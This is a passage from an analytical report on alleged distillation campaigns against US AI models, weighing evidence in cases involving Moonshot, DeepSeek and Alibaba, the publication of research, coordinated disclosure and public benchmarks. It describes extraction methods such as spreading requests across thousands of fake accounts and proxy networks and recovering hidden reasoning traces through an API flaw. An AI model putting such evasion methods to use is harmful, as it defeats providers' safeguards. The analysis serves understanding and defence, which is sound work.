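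The Zhipu figure assumes that all the exchanges Anthropic counted went through the 273 accounts Anthropic mentions. Google's case is missing because The Decoder doesn't report the number of accounts.

If the 670 exchanges per account in Anthropic's first disclosure were spread over three months, each account would have sent about seven a day, which is light use. A programmer using a coding agent, which calls the model after every step, could easily send more in an hour. Moonshot's relay accounts averaged under six requests a day, and the users in OpenAI's case sent two. Only Alibaba and Zhipu averaged hundreds of exchanges a day per account, and a small business with an automated help desk might do the same.

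Academic research can generate more requests from a single account. Javaheri and colleagues drew their 256 answers to each test question from models they ran themselves. Doing the same through an API on a 500-question benchmark would take 128,000 requests for one model, which is more than the 100,000 or so in Google's case and nearly as many as Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek.

The content of a prompt doesn't show whether it is part of an extraction campaign either. In one example from Anthropic, the prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many customers might write that. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It lists the warning signs as high volume in a few areas, repetitive structure, and a focus on whatever is most useful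 for training. But a benchmark study also sends thousands of prompts built on one template about one narrow skill, so it shows the first two signs and often the third.

Concealment is a better way to tell the operators in these cases from academics. An academic normally has one account in a real name, whereas the operators used false identities, stolen cards and thousands of accounts at once. They deliberately spread their requests across those accounts. Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts share payment methods and send matching patterns of traffic at coordinated times. It also found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A well-run campaign would therefore aim for a low average number of requests per account, and a limit on each account would mostly make the operators open more of them.

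Even concealment does not always indicate extraction, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and a scientist there can reach it only through the same resellers that distillers use. In its September report, Anthropic describes one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, including someone drafting a virology grant application. Anthropic considered that work worrying for other reasons, but the example shows that researchers and distillers can share a proxy network. Toner told the Senate that companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse and have to weigh prevention against keeping their products easy to use.

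### How strong the attribution is

A provider sees much more than the text of a prompt. For its February cases, Anthropic says it compared IP addresses, examined request metadata, and in some cases checked its findings with other companies that had seen the same operators. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic can evidently also read much of the conversations. Its September report describes a person, probably connected with the Chinese military, who gave surveillance footage to what they believed was Kimi.

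If these descriptions are accurate, the case that employees of the named firms were using Claude is strong, because the metadata is unlikely to match several senior people at one company by coincidence. But outsiders have to take the word of Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses, because it has not released the logs, the account records or the matches. The same September report lists web domains and a network address for a chain of deceptive dating apps, so that others can look for them, but nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have a good reason to withhold these details, since future operators could use them to avoid detection.

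A provider can find out who requested its data more easily than what happened to the data afterwards. Anthropic states as fact that its outputs went into three versions of Qwen, but doesn't explain how it knows. Alibaba's engineers may have told Claude. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, and if Alibaba's staff did the same, the evidence could be very good. Anthropic also guesses at motives. It suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free model to collect conversations to replay through Claude. Its main reason is that most of the replaying began as the free period was ending. Xiaomi could equally have launched the trial to win customers and only later noticed what it could do with the data.

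OpenAI was more cautious, linking a core group of users to Moonshot but saying it was not sure that all the operators belonged together. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many users were linked to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded.

The three US agencies' advisory gives official support to the companies' claims. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it lists which models each firm targeted and how the firms disguised their requests. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but they may also have relied largely on what the companies gave them, in which case the advisory and the companies' reports don't independently confirm each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they share such findings with the authorities.

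### The case of Kimi K3

The dispute over Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, shows that suspicious traffic is far from proof that a model was copied. Within a week of the release, Kratsios had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Some researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

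*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, published in August 2026, provides some evidence of extraction. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk found a way to recover reasoning that US developers hide, and reported the flaw to the companies before publishing. They then tested whether open-weight models reason in the same words. According to The Indian Express, they gave each open-weight model the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning on 90 questions and let it continue. For certain prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Inkling, an open-weight model from the US company Thinking Machines, and a model from DeepSeek showed no such similarity to Claude.

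The comparison models make the most innocent explanation less likely. If all good reasoning models ended up phrasing their thoughts alike, Inkling and the DeepSeek model should have resembled Claude too. Even so, the researchers rightly wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 could have picked up the style from transcripts that Moonshot bought from a reseller, from text on the public web, or from another model that someone else had trained on Claude. In each case Kimi K3 would derive from Claude in some sense, but only a comparison with Moonshot's training data could show which route the text took. Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar ability. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that a student model can pick up a teacher's style while learning little of its skill.

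The DeepSeek result casts doubt on using such similarity to detect extraction. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of extracting Claude's reasoning by the same technique as Moonshot, yet a DeepSeek model passed the test. DeepSeek may have finished training that model before the July campaign, or it may have rewritten the traces enough to remove the resemblance. The test could therefore miss extraction by a developer that cleans its data well and overstate it for one that is careless about phrasing.

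The activity OpenAI observed peaked eight days after Kimi K3's release, so only the low-volume activity of early July could have contributed to the released model, and only very late in its development. The July evidence therefore gives limited support to Business Today's suggestion that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to develop K3. Anthropic's figures are more consistent with extraction having contributed to K3, because its count for Moonshot starts in May and the February campaign was earlier still.

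The White House and Anthropic also differ on which model Moonshot targeted. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. According to Anthropic's September report, most of the relayed Moonshot requests went to Opus, a different line of models. The report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, and the only firm it describes as having tried to extract Fable's abilities is Zhipu, which gave up and turned to other models. The White House may have had other information, but Anthropic has published nothing to support the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable.

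Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. A company could make that statement even if it had trained part of a model on Claude's answers, as long as it built most of the model by other means. The denial also came before Anthropic's and OpenAI's September reports, so it doesn't address their more specific claims. China's commerce ministry said the US agencies' accusations had no "factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures if Washington moved to suppress Chinese AI companies, The Insider reports. A blanket denial from a government with an obvious stake is weak evidence. Asking the accused to prove that they didn't extract anything wouldn't help either, because the accusers hold all the logs.

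### How much rivals gained

American officials and companies have mostly claimed that distillation matters a great deal. Anthropic wrote in February that the apparently rapid progress of the Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from US models. The three agencies went further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese firms lock in gains with each generation of US models they distill, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research.

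Anthropic's claim also supports its case for limiting exports of advanced chips to China. Good Chinese models make such limits look ineffective, but if those models owe much of their quality to Claude, the limits may be working after all. The claim could still be true, but Anthropic's interest in it is a reason to want numbers, and the company has given few. In September it said its own research had found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It published no scores, and did not describe the student model or what it compared the student with.

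Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models at the research institute Ai2, thinks the alarm over distillation has gone too far. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he accepts that some Chinese firms are breaking into APIs to obtain hidden reasoning, and he wants it stopped. But he objects to the term "distillation attacks" because he fears it could lead people to associate all distillation with this abuse, and so lead to hasty policy. He says developers at every level use distillation, mostly in post-training and often as one step in a longer process. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2's Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer for OpenAI asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

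Lambert also explains why the contribution is so hard to measure. Suppose a developer uses GPT to write a first batch of examples, trains a small model on them to convert PDF files into clean text, runs that model over millions of documents, and trains a new language model on the results. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT. GPT certainly helped, but most of the new model's knowledge came from the documents, and a different tool might have converted them almost as well. Lambert has an interest here too, because a crackdown on distillation could hurt the open models he builds, but his example is valid regardless.

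Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions, but in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* they call the amount of ability that distillation transfers "unclear and disputed", because a rival has to fit another model's outputs into its own training, and the result isn't always an improvement. They acknowledge that Chinese companies make genuine advances, but worry that distillation makes those advances look more independent than they are, leading American policymakers to overestimate China. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues instead that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models.

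The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek amount to less than a fifth of the 800,000 worked solutions used to train DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, and many of the exchanges were not worked solutions. They probably don't account for much of DeepSeek's progress, though examples from a stronger teacher model may be worth more than ones DeepSeek generated itself. If Alibaba had kept only 1% of its 151 million exchanges after filtering, it would still have had about 1.5 million examples, nearly twice the R1 set. The largest campaigns therefore collected enough data to make a difference, but whether the data did so depends on what Alibaba's models could already do. In Javaheri's experiments, small Qwen models gained very little from a teacher once they had also been through reinforcement learning.

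Rivals' own research also seems to have contributed to their progress. DeepSeek used its own R1 as a teacher, which suggests that it could produce reasoning data without an American model. CNAS notes MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. These accounts are evidence of competence, but they can't rule out distillation, because a paper can describe a training method accurately and leave out where some of the examples came from. Lambert counts Nemotron among the only models whose post-training data is open, so outsiders can't inspect the mixture behind Kimi, Qwen or DeepSeek, or behind Claude or GPT.

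The lag between closed models and the best open-weight ones is ambiguous evidence of copying. A short lag could mean copying, because a student model can learn from a teacher soon after the teacher appears, but it could also mean that the rivals have good engineers and read the same papers. A lag that never closes is just as ambiguous. Lambert reports an argument by the investor Kevin Xu that firms which depend on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. On that view a permanent lag is a sign of copying, but it could equally result from having fewer chips. The lag is also hard to measure. Kratsios said that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, in remarks reported by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but he left open whether they really do.

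Measuring what distillation contributed requires knowing how good the same model would have been without it. The accused companies could answer this best, by training a model twice from the same starting point, once with the extracted data and once with whatever they would have used instead. A developer that lost access to Claude would turn to its own models, other open-weight models, human experts or more reinforcement learning. Distillation's contribution is the advantage it gives over those substitutes, which might be a few weeks saved or an ability the developer could not otherwise have reached.

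American developers could roughly estimate how much extraction mattered. They could train one copy of an open-weight base model on the kind and number of exchanges they observed, train another on the best freely available data, and publish both sets of scores. OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment came fairly close to this, but it didn't measure what a rival gains from the visible outputs alone.

Anthropic has said that early evidence suggests its newer safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%, according to International Business Times UK. This may provide a partial test, because if Chinese models depended on Claude, their progress should slow. But the same article reports claims that the firms moved to OpenAI's models, whose defences were reportedly looser, and if so they always had a model to distil from. Models they have already trained would also retain any capabilities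 gained through distillation. For a clean test, the leading US developers would have to shut off extraction at about the same time, and researchers would then have to compare the next generation of rival models with what their earlier rate of progress would have predicted.

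## Does publishing research papers give capabilities away?

A rival can learn from a research paper that a technique works and how to use it, which may save months of experiments. But a paper can't supply the tailor-made examples that a copier gets by querying a model. Leading developers have still become more secretive about their methods, apparently more because of commercial competition than extraction. Papers about extraction are a special case because they can teach people how to do it, but in the three main examples so far, the researchers dealt with the affected companies before publishing.

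### What papers and queries each supply

At a minimum, a paper shows that something works, so other teams no longer have to worry that the idea is a dead end. A fuller paper also explains the method and may come with code or training data.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that insights, code and trained weights help different people. A strong insight is most useful to a highly capable group that couldn't quite have reached it alone. Code mostly helps less capable groups, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model themselves.

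Queries to a model supply a different set of things:

| What a rival might want | From a paper | From queries |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that an ability is achievable | Yes | Yes, once the model is on sale |
| The training method | If the authors describe it | Hardly at all |
| The original code and training data | If the authors release them | Hardly at all |
| New worked examples on any chosen subject | No | Yes |
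| Grades for a student model's own answers | No | Yes |

DeepSeek's first reported campaign against Claude shows how specific these requests can be. According to Anthropic, its operators asked Claude for reasoning and grades, and also had it write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. A developer in China might well need such examples, but no American company would have published them in a paper.

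A published method and a teacher model can each partly replace the other. Javaheri and colleagues used a public recipe for reinforcement learning, with software and training questions from one research group and an algorithm that another had published in 2024. Most of their student models gained more from this recipe than from a teacher's answers, and only the Llama and Gemma students gained much from having both. The study used small models and tested them on mathematics, but its results suggest that a good paper can sometimes help a rival about as much as a large collection of answers.

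### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models offer a comparison, because one company announced a breakthrough without its method and another then published its own method. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that scores rose with more of this training and more time to think. It published benchmark results and a few sample chains of thought. It did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the training data, and it hid the raw chains of thought from customers. Competitors therefore learned that the approach worked and roughly what to try.

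DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months later, with downloadable weights and a paper. The paper describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, starting from DeepSeek's own base model. For each question the model wrote a group of answers, and a program gave each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct. The algorithm, called GRPO, then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

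A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. On a competition mathematics exam, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

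The central idea of DeepSeek's paper can be stated in one line, and a competent team could implement it quickly. The paper also reported two approaches that had failed. Knowing which approaches failed can save a competitor a lot of computing power, and this is very hard to learn by querying the finished model. DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code.

Within days, researchers at Berkeley reported a similar effect in a small model that learned to solve a number puzzle, at a cost of about $30. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began a project to rebuild the missing data and code. Another group applied the recipe to a range of open base models and released the results, which Javaheri and colleagues built on when they tested defences against distillation. DeepSeek's openness therefore helped people who study how to protect models as well as people who want to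 build them.

The four-month gap is not a reliable measure of how long secrecy delayed DeepSeek. DeepSeek may already have been close to the method, since its researchers had published GRPO before o1 came out. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of copying one of its models to build R1, which DeepSeek disputed. If the accusation is true, querying OpenAI's model helped DeepSeek build R1, but it could hardly have revealed GRPO, which DeepSeek had already published. The episode does show that withholding a method doesn't protect it for long when capable rivals know it exists. It also shows that a detailed paper helps people further behind the most, since they could follow the recipe but probably would not have invented it.

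### Whom publication helps

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Nick Bostrom, 2017) argues that developers should decide separately about each kind of openness. Bostrom expected that sharing science and source code would benefit most people in the near term by spreading useful techniques. In the long term, he worried about the race to build extremely advanced AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, more developers will be close behind the leader. A leader that needed six months to build and test a safety mechanism might then be overtaken by a less careful developer. It might also have to reject a safer but slower design to stay ahead.

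Bostrom also gave reasons for openness. Wide access makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Outsiders may also be especially helpful with safety, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" so long as it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also intensify the race.

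He notes that once algorithms are public, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. He didn't discuss what this implies for extraction, which supplies data. Published methods may make a leading model's answers more valuable to a rival, because the rival already knows how to use them.

Bostrom also thought the right policy might change over time. Anything published long before the critical stage will have spread by then, so a developer could start open and become closed later. But if a developer can withdraw its openness, nobody can rely on that openness as a promise to share the benefits. OpenAI's path from GPT-2 to o1 illustrates the problem.

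Shevlane and Dafoe ask only whether publishing a piece of research leads to more deliberate misuse than it prevents. They leave out economic growth, scientific progress and public accountability, so even if publishing did lead to more misuse, that wouldn't show that researchers should keep the work secret. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on how many people will look for a way to defend against the misuse, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread.

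Publication helps attackers most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the effect of publication differs between fields. A software flaw is usually easy to patch, and the vendor can send the patch to everybody. But criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

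Shevlane and Dafoe had fraudsters and propagandists in mind rather than commercial copiers, but their conditions are also useful for judging whether a publication helps extraction. Publishing training methods does badly by those conditions. DeepSeek's paper helped many groups in the Goldilocks zone, while knowing how to train a reasoning model does little to stop someone from copying one. The case for publishing such methods must rest mostly on the benefits that Shevlane and Dafoe set aside. Those were large for R1, because hundreds of researchers could study and improve a technique that had belonged to a few companies.

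Publishing safety findings usually helps other developers much more than it helps copiers. If one developer finds a way to catch a model deceiving its users, every other developer can use it, and a copier gains little ability from it. One exception is training on people's ratings of answers, which grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Research on detection can also help people avoid being detected. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that could both write fake news and detect it. When its makers discarded the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. If a company published its exact rules for spotting distillation, copiers could similarly test their traffic against them, so the company has a good reason to share such rules only with other defenders.

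Papers that describe attacks on an API are closer to computer security than most AI research is, because one company controls the API and can change it for all customers at once. Whether publishing an attack helps defenders depends largely on whether the weakness is superficial or comes from what makes the model useful.

### What frontier developers publish now

The best-known evidence of growing secrecy is an April 2025 Financial Times report, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and says that researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general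 use now." Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and almost all language models now use this network design, including those of Google's competitors.

Six months is longer than DeepSeek took to follow o1, so an embargo of that length could protect a real lead. But a wish to protect methods can't explain some of the reported restrictions. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the company blocks some papers, including comparisons that put Gemini in a bad light. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said it had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A paper showing that Gemini lost a comparison would give a copier almost nothing, but it would be useful to customers and scientists, who lose most when a company hides such results.

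According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replies that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the new process tells researchers early which work they can publish. Both claims may well be true, but the number of papers doesn't show whether the most important ones are missing. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know what the company turned down.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

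The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team updated the questions, raised the standard for several of them, and scored some companies for the first time. Six of the 13 companies didn't write their own reports, so the researchers looked for the information themselves. Companies that do prepare a report tend to score considerably higher. Comparing the same companies over time deals with only some of these problems, but the falls were uneven enough to be informative. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. At least one company, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its score was among the highest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also says that transparency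 declined, but it restates the Transparency Index's finding and doesn't provide a second measurement.

Fear of extraction doesn't explain these scores very well. A company's energy use or the economic effects of its products would do little to help someone train a copy. Wan and colleagues also find that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, although all three offered the weights of their main models for download. Those weights are far more useful to a copier than anything the index covers, yet the companies said little about how they made them. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, so customers' demands may matter more than the danger of copying.

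Developers still publish safety research. In March 2025 Anthropic released two long papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers had traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to produce an answer. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a joint paper on monitoring chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. This fits Bostrom's view that safety techniques are the easiest thing to share. But a company can publish excellent research on methods and still say little about the safety of the model it is selling.

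Google, for example, published a six-page model card, or summary of a model's properties and tests, for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making a preview of the model public, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The lawmakers complained that the card contained no substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had taken part in the testing. Disclosing whether they had taken part would hardly have helped anyone copy Gemini.

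### Results without the model

OpenAI now publishes somewhat more of its work in mathematics, but it has not released the model that produced it. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but it didn't explain the architecture, training data or cost, as The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reported. By August 2026 it was publishing research results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model.

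The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI included abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the groups. It also translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. But OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and did not name the model.

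OpenAI had consulted a group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to publish promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group had not endorsed the results, so Engadget's report that it confirmed them seems to be a mistake. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the group also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community can't use.

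The release probably gives away little of the model's ability. International Business Times notes that the manuscripts carry an open-source licence, so rivals can presumably train on them. But there are only 722 manuscripts, less than a thousandth of the number of worked solutions that DeepSeek used to train its smaller R1 models. The *s1* team needed only 1,000 examples, but those included full reasoning traces, which finished proofs lack. Rivals also learn which problems the model can solve, which may be the most useful information in the collection for a strong competitor.

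Keeping the prompts secret also may not protect much. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the prompts would reveal little about how OpenAI trained the model, and a copier can't query a model that isn't for sale. Seeing the prompts would help mathematicians, because a prompt might contain a hint that contributed to the result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

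Publication has already exposed errors. On 7 October, one day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version then. A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct, either. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. His team could find the mismatch only because OpenAI had published both documents.

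Only a small circle can do the same for the company's latest claim. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Their concern is accuracy rather than copying. Waiting might be sensible if the delay is short, though the 722 manuscripts suggest that a wider readership finds mistakes quickly.

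### Publishing research on extraction

When researchers discover how to extract something from a commercial model, they usually follow a custom from computer security called coordinated disclosure. They report the weakness to those affected and publish after the companies have had time to respond. Three cases show how differently this can turn out:

| | Carlini and colleagues (2024) | Reasoning-trace vulnerability (August 2026) | Javaheri and colleagues (September 2026) |
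|---|---|---|---|
| Companies informed | OpenAI and Google, among others | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Companies' response | OpenAI and Google changed their APIs | All three reportedly adjusted their APIs | All three approved publication |
| What the researchers published | The attack, its cost and some results | The flaw and a comparison with open-weight models | The attack and tests of defences |

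The attack by Carlini and colleagues most resembles an ordinary software case. It relied on particular API settings, so the companies could respond without changing their models. After the fix, readers could still learn from the paper but could no longer repeat the attack cheaply on the same services.

The researchers who found a way to expose hidden reasoning told the companies about a month before publishing their August 2026 paper. The Indian Express describes the problem as patched, but it also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying only that the company had "begun building short-term mitigations". The quotation is better evidence, at least for Anthropic, and it suggests that the paper appeared before a lasting fix was ready. The researchers also warned that the flaw could expose users' passwords and the keys that give programs access to an API. Anthropic denied that the researchers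 had obtained personal data from its systems. Customers still had reason to want to know about the risk, so that they could decide what to include in their requests.

The weakness that Javaheri and colleagues studied may have no simple patch. Copiers can rebuild useful reasoning from what customers see, and a company could prevent this only by making its answers less informative. The researchers give the example of a proof, where removing steps to frustrate a copier would equally frustrate a mathematician who had asked for it. Waiting for a fix would therefore have meant waiting indefinitely, and the three companies' approval suggests that they saw little to gain from waiting.

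The main argument for publishing attacks is that serious attackers often know about them already. Javaheri and colleagues believe this is likely for many of their results, but they can't prove it. The evidence is better for the reasoning traces. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was recovering Claude's hidden reasoning in July, before the paper appeared. If that is right, keeping the paper secret would not have protected Claude from DeepSeek, but it might have protected Claude from smaller firms that could afford the queries and hadn't found the technique.

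Carlini and colleagues also defended publishing by pointing out that another team had found the same weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe would accept only part of this defence. They argue that researchers shouldn't publish something dangerous merely because others are about to, since everyone could reason that way. Researchers should instead ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. But a second discovery is also evidence that attackers could find the weakness on their own, which does count in favour of publishing.

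Defenders also need to know which attacks work. Javaheri and colleagues showed that one well-known defence looked effective straight after distillation but failed once the student models had gone through reinforcement learning. A company that relied on the earlier tests might have given its customers worse answers and gained very little protection. Private warnings to three large companies would not have reached smaller developers or the academics who design defences.

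The case for delay is strongest when a fix exists and the company needs time to install it, as with Carlini and colleagues. It is weaker when attackers are already using the technique, and weaker still when no fix is expected. Shevlane and Dafoe report one researcher's observation that delays for software flaws often last only about a month, and the companies got roughly that long for the reasoning-trace vulnerability. Anthropic might reasonably have wanted longer. But a company that could postpone publication indefinitely could also suppress findings that were merely embarrassing, and the reports about DeepMind give some reason to think that companies would be tempted.

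## Do public benchmarks help those who copy models?

Someone copying a model can put a public benchmark's questions to the teacher model and use the benchmark's scoring code to reward the student model for right answers. Academics have documented both uses with mathematics problems. We can only infer whether the companies accused of extraction in 2026 did the same, and they had larger sources of questions. A better reason to hide a benchmark is that models otherwise learn its answers. But hiding it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in its questions, and private tests have turned out to contain many.

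### Questions as prompts

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out that good prompts are costly to produce at scale. A benchmark saves copiers much of this cost, because experts have already written the questions and answers. To test a defence against distillation, Libon and colleagues sent the teacher (the model being copied) 5,231 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. Earlier studies of such defences also used prompts from benchmark datasets.

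In the *s1* study, for example, a student model learned from 1,000 of Gemini's reasoning traces. To get them, Muennighoff and colleagues sent 59,029 questions to Google's API and saved Gemini's reasoning and answer for each. The questions came from 16 sources, mostly existing public datasets. More than half were from NuminaMath, a collection of problems from mathematics websites. Others were from benchmarks such as OlympicArena and OmniMath, and from old papers of the AIME, an American school competition. The Frontier Model Forum describes adversarial distillation in much the same terms, with copiers collecting prompts, answers and reasoning on difficult scientific problems.

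The researchers used the answer keys to help choose which 1,000 questions to keep. They had two Qwen models attempt every question, compared the attempts with the reference solutions, and threw out any question that either model solved. From the rest they picked questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those for which Gemini's reasoning was long. The student trained on these questions solved 15 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. A student trained on 1,000 randomly chosen questions solved 11, and one trained on the whole collection solved 16. On a larger test of 500 problems, the student trained on the selected questions scored only 2.4 percentage points higher than the one trained on random questions.

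Only 53.6% of the Gemini answers the researchers kept were correct. They accepted this because they wanted the student model to learn the reasoning process. The public answer keys were therefore useful mainly for finding questions the student couldn't already solve.

### Scoring code as a reward

SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, shows how a benchmark can also provide a reward. Each task gives a model the description of a problem in an open-source Python project, along with the code as it stood before somebody fixed it. The model has to write its own fix. The benchmark's software then runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, and further tests to make sure that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The score for the task is

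r = 1 if every test passes, and r = 0 otherwise

A developer could run the same tests on a student model's attempts and use the scores as rewards in an algorithm such as GRPO, without writing any scoring code.

Javaheri and colleagues used the same public mathematics questions for both distillation and reinforcement learning. A copier could presumably do the same with SWE-bench, but this is an inference from how its tests work. Anthropic reported in February that distillers were using Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and it didn't mention public benchmarks. If copiers can have the model they are copying write new tasks, they need published ones less.

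A benchmark's faults would also carry over into training. If a test rejects every correct solution, all of a student's honest attempts get a reward of 0, so GRPO has no difference in reward between them to learn from. If a test is too lenient, training rewards incomplete work.

### Models that have seen the test

Contamination means that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions or answers, as GPT-4 was on parts of BIG-bench. The model's score then overstates its ability. Contamination doesn't require a teacher model, and a developer can cause it by accident. It overlaps with distillation if someone trains a student on a teacher's answers to test questions and then reports the student's score on that test. Muennighoff and colleagues guarded against this by removing training questions whose wording overlapped with their tests.

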